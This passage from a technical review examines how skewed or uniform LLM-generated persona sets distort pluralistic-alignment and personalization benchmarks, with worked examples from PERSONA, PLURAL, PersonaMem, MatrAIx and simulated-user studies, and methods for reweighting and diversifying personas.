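Testing the last two causes requires new training runs. To test the effect of safety training, one would train the same model with and without the safety examples and have both versions play unpleasant people. To test the effect of outsiders' accounts, one would train one copy of a model on a group's own writing and another on the same amount of outsiders' writing about the group. Williams and colleagues trained phi-3 on Reddit posts from each group, but they had no version trained on outsiders' writing to compare it with.

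## What do skewed personas do to claims of pluralistic alignment?

A persona-based test of pluralistic alignment measures how well a model serves the personas. Whether the result applies to real people depends partly on which kind of pluralism the researchers claim, because a persona set can be good enough for one kind and useless for another.

### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. (The Overton window is the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.) A steerable model answers faithfully from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a culture or a school of ethics, when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population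 does, so if 30% of Canadians oppose a policy, a model standing in for Canadians should oppose it 30% of the time.

To test Overton pluralism, a persona set has to express every reasonable view without adding views that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) measures a model's Overton pluralism with coverage (the share of people's views that the model gives) and validity (the share of the model's views that people hold). If people hold five views and a model gives four, three of which are among the five, coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4. The number of personas behind each view doesn't matter, so a set with the wrong proportions can still work. A set that has collapsed to fewer views can't, because if the personas express only three of the five views, a model that gives just those three will get a perfect score.

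Proportions don't matter for steerable pluralism either, as long as each persona answers as real people with that viewpoint do. Suppose 60% of a religious group support a policy. A model supports it 50% of the time by default and 95% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction moves the model in the right direction but leaves it 35 points off instead of 10. If the personas are caricatures who also support the policy 95% of the time, the model will be scored as perfectly steered. Personas can also differ too little. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found that detailed personas, built from what was known about real participants, produced nearly the same preferences as personas with no features at all.

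Distributional pluralism is the most demanding form, because the answers must match the proportions in a named population. Many studies don't name one. In the review by Batzner and colleagues, 43% of the 63 persona studies were about an undifferentiated "general population", and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Matching the overall proportions may not be enough, either. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still gets the overall 50% right.

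### PERSONA as a test

PERSONA mainly tests steerable pluralism, with the personas as the viewpoints the model is steered toward. Matching the census affects who is in the set, but the test scores each answer against one persona and doesn't compare the model's answers with the distribution of American opinion.

Castricato and colleagues drew their questions from the 8,011 conversations in PRISM. They kept opening messages that had a question mark and at least five words, then removed those that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial. That left 3,868 questions, 868 of which were reserved for testing. The 317,200 preference pairs are split evenly between training and testing.

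In the benchmark, a model answers a question for a persona, and a judge model that has the persona's profile decides whether the answer needs revising to suit that person. Models that didn't see the profile passed about 5% of the time, whatever their size. Models that saw it all did best when they first summarized the parts relevant to the question. When Castricato and colleagues allowed each model up to 16 attempts, Llama 3 70B beat every OpenAI model they tested.

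The 5% shows that a generic answer can't pass, as a test of steering requires. But it seems very low to me for real people, who are often satisfied with a good generic answer, so the judge may require more personalization than real users do.

The summaries most often left out age and lifestyle, and different models left out mostly the same traits. Castricato and colleagues suggest that these traits were the least relevant to the questions. That may be right, but the models could also share a bias about what matters to people, and the benchmark provides no way to tell which explanation is correct.

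The human check is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because only four people imitated each of the 20 personas, choosing between answers to ten questions. The researchers then reduced these choices to one answer per question for each persona by taking the majority choice of three of the four, which hides any disagreement about what such a person would want. The paper is also unclear about which model did best. It credits GPT-4 with high agreement with the participants, but reports higher agreement for Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large.

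### GPT-4 at every step

A more basic problem is circularity. PERSONA used GPT-4 in almost every step, so an error in the model's picture of people could pass through the whole process without being checked against contrary evidence.

| Step | GPT-4's part | Possible effect of a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the personas | Removes profiles that look inconsistent | Unusual people disappear |
| Writing the profiles | Fills in lifestyle and other open-ended parts | People resemble GPT-4's idea of them |
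| Choosing the questions | Removes uncontroversial ones | Disputes that GPT-4 doesn't recognize disappear |
| Writing the answers | Writes a generic answer and a personalized one | Nobody can prefer an answer that GPT-4 didn't think of |
| Recording preferences | Its personalized answer counts as the preferred one | Its guess about the person becomes the correct answer |
| Judging | Plays the persona and evaluates answers | Answers that match its guess do well |

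Suppose GPT-4 wrongly treats retired people as wanting every answer related to their family. It mentions grandchildren in the answers it personalizes for them, the dataset records those answers as preferred, and the judge favours models that mention grandchildren. The steps are consistent with one another even though no retired person took part in any of them.

Castricato and colleagues chose this design to evaluate models under the same preferences that had generated the data, and to keep differences in the models' abilities from affecting those preferences. Both make the test easier to repeat. Using another company's model as the judge would make the test less circular, but only where the two models don't make the same mistakes about people.

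*Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) has a model answer prompts written for different personas, rank its own answers, and then learn from the rankings. The formula for the ranking step includes the question but not the persona. The preferences may therefore come from a single judge, even if the questions come from a varied set of personas.

### Close to the personas, far from the people

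Suppose 70% of people would answer yes to a question and 30% would answer no, but 90% of the personas answer yes and 10% answer no. Two models are tested on this question.

| | Yes | Distance from personas | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20 points | 0 |
| Personas | 90% | 0 | 20 points |
| Model A | 88% | 2 points | 18 points |
| Model B | 72% | 18 points | 2 points |

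Model A is 18 points off the public but 2 points off the personas, so a researcher who tests it against the personas might report that it represents the public almost perfectly. The test also ranks it above a model that nearly matches the public.

In general, if the personas differ from real people by e points and a model differs from the personas by d points, the model's true error is between |e − d| and e + d points. For Model A, that is between 18 and 22 points. A model that matches the personas perfectly has the same error as the personas. The researcher can't calculate the range without knowing e, which requires asking real people.

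The example is plausible because personas often overstate the majority's share. If the model being tested overstates it in the same way, it will also land near 90%, and it will score well partly because it makes the same error as the personas.

The same skew can change which answer a system chooses. Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, in which each member of a jury rates an answer and a formula, such as the average, combines the ratings. Suppose a one-sided answer gets 1 from everyone on the yes side and 0 from everyone else, while a balanced answer gets 0.75 from everyone. With a jury of real people, 70% of them on the yes side, the balanced answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. With a jury of personas, 90% of them on the yes side, the one-sided answer wins by 0.90 to 0.75, and 30% of the public get an answer they rate at zero. Sorensen and colleagues accept that training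 may need simulated jurors, but would ideally have people validate the evaluation.

### How the error gets into training

Preference training can build the same error into a model. In the usual method, the difference between the rewards for two answers depends on how many people prefer each one:

reward difference = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

The reward difference is ln(70/30) = 0.85 for the people and ln(90/10) = 2.20 for the personas. Training multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer A by e^(reward difference / β), where β is the penalty for moving away from the original model. The table shows how often a model that starts out giving answer A 50% of the time would give it if training ran to completion.

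| Penalty β | Answer A, trained on people | Answer A, trained on personas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 98.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | almost 100% |

With β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the data, so the personas' 20-point error becomes the model's error. If the researcher then tests the model on the same personas, the model gets a perfect score.

Weaker penalties exaggerate the majority even when the preferences come from real people. So correcting the personas wouldn't be enough to produce a distributionally pluralistic model, because the training method also has to preserve the minority's share. In practice, training usually stops well before completion, which limits the exaggeration. But when Sorensen and colleagues compared models with Americans' answers to opinion questions, the distance for Gemma 7B was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after it, on a scale where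 0 is a perfect match. The distance also grew for most of the other models they tested.

Each PERSONA pair belongs to a profile, so training on the pairs would teach a model GPT-4's predictions of what a person with that profile wants.

### Data from real people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models in late 2023 and rated the replies. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of raters. Mistral 7B rose seven places when only participants from Africa were counted, and Llama 7B fell seven places when only those from Asia were. Some of this variation is probably noise, because even random groups of 100 participants ranked the top models quite differently.

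Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. The model chosen by 100 white Americans tended to suit the US public as a whole slightly better than the one chosen by a representative 100, but it suited non-white Americans worse. A persona set that underrepresents minority groups could have the same effect, and an average over the whole population wouldn't reveal it. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when compared with up to three others.

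PRISM includes groups of about 300 people in each of the US and the UK, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. But its participants don't represent the world's population, because they all speak English, came from a crowdwork website, and are disproportionately white, Western and educated. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) counted nine PRISM participants from India, nine from Japan, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. Nine people are too few to estimate Indian opinion, but a persona set could easily supply nine thousand "Indians" and make the problem less visible.

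Human raters can also choose only among the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious and secular ones. When 21 models answered the same everyday questions in English, the range of values in their answers covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

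When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Prompting it for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Models trained on the independently written answers hardly shifted towards the intended values, while those trained on the deliberately varied answers beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. PERSONA partly avoids this problem because GPT-4 writes a separate answer for each persona, but the answers are still limited by GPT-4's prediction of what that persona would like.

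Zhang and colleagues used the varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. However, the participants were paid annotators from a data-labelling platform, not the people in the national survey. Only 2,215 are in the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and those subsets aren't balanced by education.

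### PLURAL and the India comparison

PLURAL, published in July 2026, combines a good sample of people with synthetic text. Its respondents come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which include interviews with nationally representative samples totalling 156,658 people in 92 countries. Agarwal and colleagues took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population on sex, age and education. For each respondent, a language model turned groups of related survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't. This produced about 500,000 preference pairs.

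The survey answers decide which side the person takes, and the model makes up the situation. In a hand check of 50 examples, 98% were faithful to the survey answers. Some country differences were lost. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic text.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this method with PersonaHub, using India as the test case. They searched PersonaHub for profiles containing "india" and found only about 1,300. They had the same models write preference pairs for these personas, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. They measured error as the average distance between the model's scores and India's on nine cultural dimensions, such as assertiveness, each scored from 1 to 7.

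| Training data | Rows | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.304 | – |
| PersonaHub personas | about 5,000 | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| PLURAL, reduced | about 5,000 | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| PLURAL, all of India | 18,096 | 0.943 | −27.7% |

The 27.7% comes from more than three times as much data, so the fair comparison is between the two sets of 5,000 rows. There, PLURAL's improvement was about two and a half times as large as PersonaHub's, even though its rows came from 100 real Indian respondents and PersonaHub's came from about 1,300 invented personas.

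This doesn't prove that the real answers made the difference. PLURAL's dilemmas all came from survey questions about values, while PersonaHub's came from short profiles that may have had little to do with values. A better control would give the PersonaHub personas the same survey questions and let a model guess their answers. The search was also crude. The term "india" also matches "Indiana" and "American Indian", and the search would miss Indians whose profiles don't mention their country.

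Even the best model was far from India's real profile. Its error of 0.943 is nearly twice the average distance (0.494) between the real profiles of the five countries that Agarwal and colleagues studied. Some of that error may come from comparing a judge model's scores with a survey of managers, who may use the scale differently. But the models trained for different countries were also much too similar. The distance between them was only about 18% of the distance between the real profiles. A different training method raised this to 30%, so some of the loss came from the training and not the data.

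Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan preferred the PLURAL-trained models to the original about 66% of the time. But they were judging which reply was more typical of their country's values, and a caricature could also do well on that question. The Indian evaluators were mostly men under 30, a much narrower group than the survey's respondents.

### When a synthetic test is good enough

The best defence of synthetic tests is that many researchers only want to know which of two methods works better. *ANTIDOTE* (2026), for example, tests shopping recommendation systems on 100 personas spread across nine kinds of preference. It presents the personas as a controlled set for comparing systems, not as an estimate of how common such shoppers are. The set doesn't need to be representative for that purpose, because the claim is only about how the systems handle a range of preferences.

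Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about their training experiment, in which GPT-4o both labelled the preferred answers and evaluated the trained models. On hand-labelled examples, GPT-4o was right 86% of the time for one dimension of values and 78% for the other. They argue that its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a large advantage for varied answers, because it labelled every version of the data. The experiment shows that varied answers help a model learn to give answers that GPT-4o judges to fit traditional values, which may differ from the answers traditional people want.

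GPT-5 Mini scored the results and also wrote some of the training data. It did both for PersonaHub and PLURAL alike, so any bias toward its own writing is less likely to distort the India comparison.

The defence fails if the personas' errors favour one of the methods, as could happen if one model had trained on the personas or came from the same family as the judge. (PERSONA shows no obvious sign of favouring the judge's family, given how badly the OpenAI models did.) It can also fail when neither model has an unfair advantage, as with Models A and B. On a yes-or-no question, the personas pick the wrong model whenever the midpoint of the two models' yes rates falls between the people's rate and the personas' rate. Models A and B answer yes 88% and 72% of the time, so the midpoint is 80%, which is between the people's 70% and the personas' 90%. If the models had answered yes 30% and 60% of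 the time, the midpoint would be 45%, below both groups' rates, and people and personas would agree on the better model. Skewed personas can therefore identify a bad model quite reliably, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two good ones.

A small survey can be enough to check a close result. If 70 out of 100 randomly chosen people answered yes, the margin of error would be about 9 points, just small enough to put the public below 80% and Model B ahead.

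## What do uniform personas do to personalization benchmarks?

A personalization benchmark tests whether a model adapts its answers to each user. When the users are personas who resemble one another or their stereotypes, a model can do well by guessing what such people usually like. A large set of personas can also give a very precise result that mostly reflects the model playing them.

### How PersonaMem works

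Most personalization benchmarks give a model a user's past conversations and a new request, then check whether the response fits what the user has revealed. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark, PersonaMem, from 20 short PersonaHub profiles. GPT-4o expanded each profile into a life history in which the user's preferences change, for example when a fan of Italian food discovers a gluten allergy. It then wrote up to 60 chatbot conversations per history in which the user mentions details from that history.

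The model under test reads the conversations along with the user's name, age, gender, race and occupation. It then picks from four responses to a new message, one that fits the user's current situation and three that use outdated or irrelevant information. On about 6,000 questions, the best models of early 2025 scored around 52%, compared with 25% for guessing. They were better at tracking how a preference had changed than at applying it to something new.

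The correct answers depend on GPT-4o's inferences about the user. In one example, a user likes a yoga class for its fixed weekly schedule and later has no time to cook. The response marked correct suggests weekly bento deliveries because the user loves routine. But many people who like a fixed exercise schedule don't want one for dinner. Three annotators checked 90 of the questions and mostly agreed with the answer key, but they were also inferring someone else's preferences.

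*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) expanded the set to 1,000 personas, again from PersonaHub, with GPT-5 writing the details. Users now reveal most of their preferences indirectly, for example in an email they want help with. OpenAI's 2025 models scored 37% to 48%.

The third version, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), builds 200 users from more than a million real social-media interactions from Meta. To protect privacy, the source dataset pools the histories of about ten people with similar interests and samples new users from each pool. Each user is therefore a blend of about ten people, and two users from the same pool differ only by chance.

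The logs contain no demographics, so the researchers sampled each user's race, gender and sexual orientation separately. GPT-5.5 then wrote a matching name, career and education. The interests are based on data, but any connection between them and the user's background comes from chance or from GPT-5.5. The pipeline also keeps a lasting preference only if many interactions support it, which probably removes most of the occasional interests that make people distinctive.

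Other benchmarks get their users from very different sources. PERMA has only ten users, from ten countries, according to *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026). *SocialPersona* (2026) uses real people's social-media data, and contrasts this with benchmarks such as PrefEval, which test whether models pick up preferences from conversation.

### Guessing from a stereotype

The first PersonaMem removed questions that a model could answer with no context. A question can pass that filter and still be easy for a model that knows the user's age and job.

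The second version labels preferences as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral, which allows a better check. GPT-5 wrote a preference for a persona, then was given only the preference and predicted what kind of person held it. If the prediction resembled the persona, the preference was labeled stereotypical. Jiang and colleagues found that models were less accurate on anti-stereotypical preferences, so the models were partly relying on what people similar to the persona usually like.

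Uniform personas can change which model scores higher on a benchmark. Suppose one model always guesses the stereotype, while another reads the user's history and is right 75% of the time, whether or not the user fits the stereotype. The first model scores higher only if more than 75% of the personas fit the stereotype.

| | Stereotype guesser | History reader |
|---|---|---|
| Personas, 80% of preferences fit the stereotype | 80% | 75% |
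| People, 55% of preferences fit the stereotype | 55% | 75% |

The benchmark prefers the model that ignores the conversations, and real users would be much better off with the other one.

### When one answer suits everyone

Personas can also be so alike that a generic answer satisfies nearly all of them. Suppose 90% of the personas want practical advice when they complain about work, and 10% want sympathy. A model that always gives practical advice scores 90%, so perfect personalization can add only 10 points. If real people split 60 to 40, perfect personalization could add 40 points. A developer who saw only the persona results might reasonably decide that personalization wasn't worth the trouble.

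PersonaMem reduces this problem by making the wrong options reasonable too. For the second version, only about 30% of the generated questions passed every filter. But GPT-5 wrote the questions and ran the filters, and a version of the same model judged the free-text answers. After training on data from this pipeline, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 53%, higher than GPT-5. The Qwen3 model may have become better at reading conversations, or it may have learned the preferences GPT-5 tends to assign to people. Testing it on real users' histories would help tell which.

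The benchmark's makers also have to decide what users want from personalization, and their view seems to have changed. In the first version, a user who now prefers Mediterranean food mentions visiting an Italian restaurant, and the model response is "Nice to hear! Though I thought you prefer Mediterranean food now." In the third version, Jiang and colleagues list telling users too explicitly what they like as a form of over-personalization. So a response that earned a point in 2025 might lose one in 2026. A set of similar personas would not reveal that some people would like being reminded and others would find it creepy.

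### How many people are 1,000 personas worth?

Shared errors limit what a researcher gains from adding personas, just as they do when averaging several models. If any two personas' errors have a correlation of ρ, a set of N personas is worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent personas. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, that is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. A hundred personas would be worth 17, and 8.3 billion would still be worth 20, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

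If half of the 1,000 personas say they are satisfied with a chatbot, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 3 points, but the correct margin is 22 points. The researcher can't detect the discrepancy by looking at how much the personas differ, because a shared error moves them all in the same direction.

A correlation of 0.05 may be optimistic. In MatrAIx, Li and colleagues had three models play the same personas in a series of product tests, with about 1,000 personas per model in each of these three:

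| Simulated users who... | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| would hesitate at a new price for Candy Land | 98% | 27% | 83% |
| would not keep using the OpenBB chatbot | 19% | 15% | 72% |
| chose a paid plan for Notion | 76% | 23% | 94% |

For Notion, a note-taking app, the three models' results differ by up to 71 points, although the usual margins of error are under 3 points. If we treat the three models as a random sample of the models a researcher might use, the differences between them account for roughly half of the total variation in the answers. ρ is then about 0.5, so 1,000 personas played by one model give about as much information as two independent answers. This estimate is very rough because it comes from only three models, but running a fourth model would clearly add more information than another thousand personas.

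The Candy Land survey also shows how uniform the answers can be. When asked about price versus quality, every persona played by GPT or Opus chose "balance", as did 98% of those played by Haiku. With Opus, cost-sensitive personas were the least likely to hesitate at the new price: 18% did, compared with 32% of those who prefer premium products. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but one would expect a large difference in the opposite direction.

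### Following a profile

MatrAIx directly tests whether the answering model follows the persona's profile. Li and colleagues chose ten behaviours, such as using emoji, joking, being polite and commenting code. For each behaviour, five personas had it in their profile and five had its opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 played all ten personas for each behaviour in four settings (a survey, a chatbot, a website and an app), which made 400 trials. The personas behaved as described in 366 trials, or 91.5%.

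Opus 4.8 was also the judge, and no person checked its verdicts, although it had to quote the behaviour it relied on. When GPT-5.6-sol played the personas, the total fell to 317. Some traits failed consistently. In the app, none of the five personas meant to be impolite was impolite, and GPT-5.6-sol failed all 20 times it tried to play a long-winded persona. Developers might most want to test on these users, since rude and rambling customers are harder to serve.

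Even a perfect score would not show that the personas resemble people. Suppose people who call themselves funny make a joke in one message out of ten. A persona that jokes in every message will pass the test, while a realistic one may fail because it made no joke in a short conversation. The questionnaire results of Xiao and colleagues are consistent with this concern, since the models that followed their assigned personalities most closely also exaggerated them the most. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't show that a MatrAIx persona withholds information, pushes back or gives up as a person would.

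The most consistent effect of a persona's traits came from the OpenBB chatbot. The personas' level of trust affected whether they would keep using it, and all three models put the four trust groups in the same order, though they differed on how many personas would leave. The same order would occur by chance about once in 576 times, so this is good evidence that the models used the profiles. But a distrustful persona that stops using a chatbot is doing little more than acting out the word "distrustful", so three models could easily produce the same order without any information about real users.

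In the meal-planning task, personas asked a chatbot for a diet plan and said how likely they were to follow it. Li and colleagues tested whether any of 82 traits were linked to the answer, using the 1,000 conversations in which GPT 5.5 played the personas. No link was significant after correction for multiple tests, even though about two thirds of the "empty nesters" gave the most common answer, compared with 46% of those changing careers. The correction matters because, with 82 tests, about four traits would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The lowest q-value was 0.51, and researchers usually require 0.05 or less.

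The profiles seem to have made little difference to this answer, but GPT 5.5 didn't play the intended personas in this run. Its records matched the planned set for only 43 of 370 shared identifiers, so Li and colleagues don't compare it with the other two models. If any trait labels were also wrong, they could have hidden a real effect.

The personas' answers about their age raise a similar doubt. When asked for their age group, personas played by GPT and Opus gave the one in their profile only 16% and 17% of the time, which is what random guessing would produce. Haiku's were right every time. A model that can consistently use emoji should be able to repeat its persona's age, so the records may have been attached to the wrong personas. Across 88 questions, two models playing the same persona typically agreed no more often than chance would predict. Mismatched records might explain part of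 that too, though probably not in the OpenBB task, where they would have eliminated the trust effect.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Researchers who compare simulated users with people on the same task don't have to guess how a realistic persona would behave. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine chatbots for maths tutoring or document writing. They then had GPT-4o play the users and rate the chatbots, and compared its ratings with the people's.

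The simulated students wrote about 90 words per message without a profile and 24 with a detailed one, compared with 16 for real students. The detailed profile also raised the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. Each simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 or $6 for a real one.

The 0.77 is impressive because GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.83 even when it read the real tutoring conversations. However, Dou and colleagues extracted the profiles from the same conversations the simulated users were supposed to reproduce, so a profile could include which mathematical concepts the student struggled with and how long their messages were. A researcher who invents a persona doesn't have this information, so the result shows what a very good profile can do and may not hold for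 an ordinary persona set.

The correlations are also between averages for 27 groups, one for each combination of chatbot and difficulty level or document type. Averaging works for comparing chatbots, but it hides differences between users, which matter most for personalization. When two people used the same chatbot to write about the same topic, their ratings on a 1-to-10 scale differed by more than a point 42% of the time.

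Dou and colleagues then used the best simulated users to test 18 chatbots. For the experience of writing a document, 17 of the 18 scored between 8.8 and 9.1. People had also rated most of the original nine chatbots about equally on this task, so the chatbots may be similar. But with scores this close, the test can do little more than identify the one bad chatbot.

The gap is larger in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, an AI agent completed 63.6% of its tasks when people played the customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played customers, completing up to 77.8%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The study combined six measures of similarity to people into a score out of 100. The best simulated customer scored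 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.1. Four models trained specifically to imitate users did worse than the leading general models. Agents succeeded less often with these four models than with people, apparently because these models struggled to follow the task instructions. The human customers were also playing assigned roles, so they may have been more patient than someone who had really lost a booking.

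The automatic scoring was another source of error, and more realistic personas wouldn't fix it. The scoring checks whether the customer's records end up in the expected state. People thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations scored as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those scored as successes.

The gap also appears outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing, and found large differences in how often each kind of behaviour occurred. The size of the gap depended on the model and the behaviour.

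Imperfect personas can still help build an assistant that people like. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) used simulated week-long routines for 1,000 personas to train an assistant that offers help without being asked. The assistant then adjusted to each real user's feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses, and their trust grew over several sessions. Some of the benefit must come from the adjustment, which can correct what the personas got wrong.

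### Can a persona test replace a field experiment?

Companies often compare two methods, such as two ways of writing adverts, by trying both on real customers. Kang (2025), in *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking*, proves when personas can take the customers' place without changing the rules of the test. There are two conditions:

- **Only the total is visible.** The method being tested sees an overall score for each advert and never the individual responses.
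- **The evaluation is blind.** The score depends only on the advert, and not on who or what produced it.

If both conditions hold, switching from people to personas is, for the method, just like switching from customers in New York to customers in Jakarta. If either fails, the switch can change more than the audience. For example, two panels might give every advert the same overall score while their members vote in opposite ways. A method with access to individual votes could then behave differently with each panel.

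The theorem is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. It doesn't show that the personas will prefer the same advert as the customers, and Kang says explicitly that the scores need not match. A program that rated adverts by their file size would satisfy both conditions. Results from Jakarta may also not hold in New York. The conditions make a persona test fair to the methods, but only data from real customers can show whether the test picks the right method for them.

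Kang also works out how many personas the test needs. Let Δ be the difference between two adverts' average scores, and σ the standard deviation of the individual scores. The signal is

κ = Δ² / (2σ²)

and the number of independent persona evaluations per advert should be at least

L = (2/κ) × ln(1/δ)

where δ is the acceptable chance of ranking the two the wrong way round. If the averages differ by 0.1 on a five-point scale and σ is 0.5, κ is 0.02. For a 5% chance of error, L is 100 × ln 20, or about 300. Since some pairs of adverts are nearly identical, Kang sets κ low enough that 95% of pairs have a stronger signal, which allows up to another 5% of errors.

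In a worked example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated adverts for eight invented products while playing personas from Twin-2K-500. The required number ranged from 46 for an electric car to 1,303 for a Swiss watch and averaged 469. The experiment that inspired the example used 200, enough for only three of the eight products.

These numbers of personas are enough only to show which advert the Gemini personas prefer. To learn about customers, the researcher also has to consider the errors that the personas share. An error that raises both adverts' scores equally cancels out, but a shared liking for one style of advert doesn't. If the personas' errors about the difference between two adverts have a correlation of 0.05, then however many personas the researcher uses, they give no more information about that difference than 20 independent ones would, and even the electric car needed 46.

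The formula also gives a smaller required number when personas are more uniform. If σ in the first example were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the required number would fall from 300 to 75, and the test would look four times as efficient because the personas disagreed less.

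## Can persona sets be made more representative and more varied?

Researchers can noticeably improve persona sets, mostly by adding information about real people. Rearranging existing personas helps less. No method tested so far makes both the mix of personas and their answers match those of real people.

### Reweighting and selecting personas

Importance sampling corrects the proportions in a set by counting some personas more than others:

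weight = share of this kind among people / share of this kind among personas

Suppose half of a population is outgoing and half is shy, but three of the four personas in a set are outgoing. A researcher asks each persona whether they would share their location with a chatbot.

| Persona | Share of this kind, people | Share of this kind, personas | Weight | Would share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, outgoing | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | Yes |
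| Ben, outgoing | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | Yes |
| Carla, outgoing | 50% | 75% | 0.67 | No |
| Dev, shy | 50% | 25% | 2.00 | No |

Without weights, 50% would share their location. With them, the figure is (0.67 + 0.67) / 4 = 33%. But Dev now carries half of the total weight. If the model wrongly answered no for Dev, correcting that answer would raise the estimate to 83%. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 16 / 5.33 = 3, so the four weighted personas are equivalent to three equally weighted ones.

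Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, used the same ratio to select personas by personality. They had a model write about 160,000 profiles from the posts of Reddit, Twitter and blog users, and a model then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona. For each one, they estimated how common similar answers were among a million real people and among the personas. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios, which removed those whose answers were most overrepresented.

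A second step, optimal transport, matched the remaining personas to people so that their answers were as similar as possible overall. Personas whose answers were close to those of their human matches were more likely to enter the final set of 5,000.

Using a personality questionnaire to select personas reduced the average error on that questionnaire by 29%, compared with a random draw from the same pool. It reduced the error by only 5% on three other questionnaires, which covered grit, planning for the future and traits linked to being a firstborn child.

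Hu and colleagues also report an error 33% lower than that of the best existing set on those three questionnaires, but the error of a random draw from their pool was already 29% lower. So most of the advantage came from the pool, probably because its profiles were based on real people's writing. Selection also did little to improve the correlations between traits, where the average error fell from 0.38 to 0.37.

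The gains may be small partly because the method selects personas by their answers, without separating errors in the profiles from errors in how the model plays them. If the model plays mildly outgoing people as extreme extraverts, the method will pick more reserved personas to compensate. The extraversion scores will then look right, but the set will contain too many reserved people, which could distort answers to other questions.

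The million people are also an imperfect target. They took the test for fun on a public website, so they aren't a random sample of humanity.

### Searching for the full range

Paglieri and colleagues wanted a program that could produce a wide range of personas for any subject, rather than personas that matched a population. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program and kept the versions that produced the most varied answers.

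1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires on subjects from conspiracy theories to elderly villagers in Japan. Each had a few axes, usually two or three, such as trust in institutions and support for radical change.
2. The program placed 25 personas at different points along the axes, and a model expanded each into a profile.
3. Gemma 3 27B answered the questionnaire as each persona, which turned the persona into a point in a space with one dimension per axis.
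4. AlphaEvolve, a Google system for improving code, rewrote the program and its prompts based on the scores. It repeated this for 500 rounds.

One of the six scores was coverage, the share of the space within a certain distance of at least one persona. The researchers set the distance so that the same number of evenly spread points would cover about 99% of the space. For example, four evenly spaced personas can cover an axis from 0 to 1 if each covers 0.125 on either side. Personas at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 would cover only 65% of it, because the ranges of the first three overlap and no persona is near the middle.

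On ten new questionnaires, the best program covered 82% of the space with 25 personas. With 100 personas and a stricter distance, it covered 59%, compared with 31% for NVIDIA's Nemotron personas. A simpler program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote with the same goal covered 52%.

These scores are partly a result of writing the measured traits into the personas. One persona, a former electrician called Elias, says "My AGI Threat Appraisal is sky-high at 0.91", and the questionnaire then measures AGI threat appraisal. A model can give matching answers without knowing much about electricians.

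The comparison with human personality data is more informative. The generated personas covered 63% of the human range, compared with 52% for Nemotron and 91% for a separate group of real people. They also matched the human proportions better than Nemotron did, even though the program wasn't designed for this. A set that covers more of the range can match the proportions better than one that clusters in the middle. However, the program takes the axes as input, and these presumably included the traits the test would measure.

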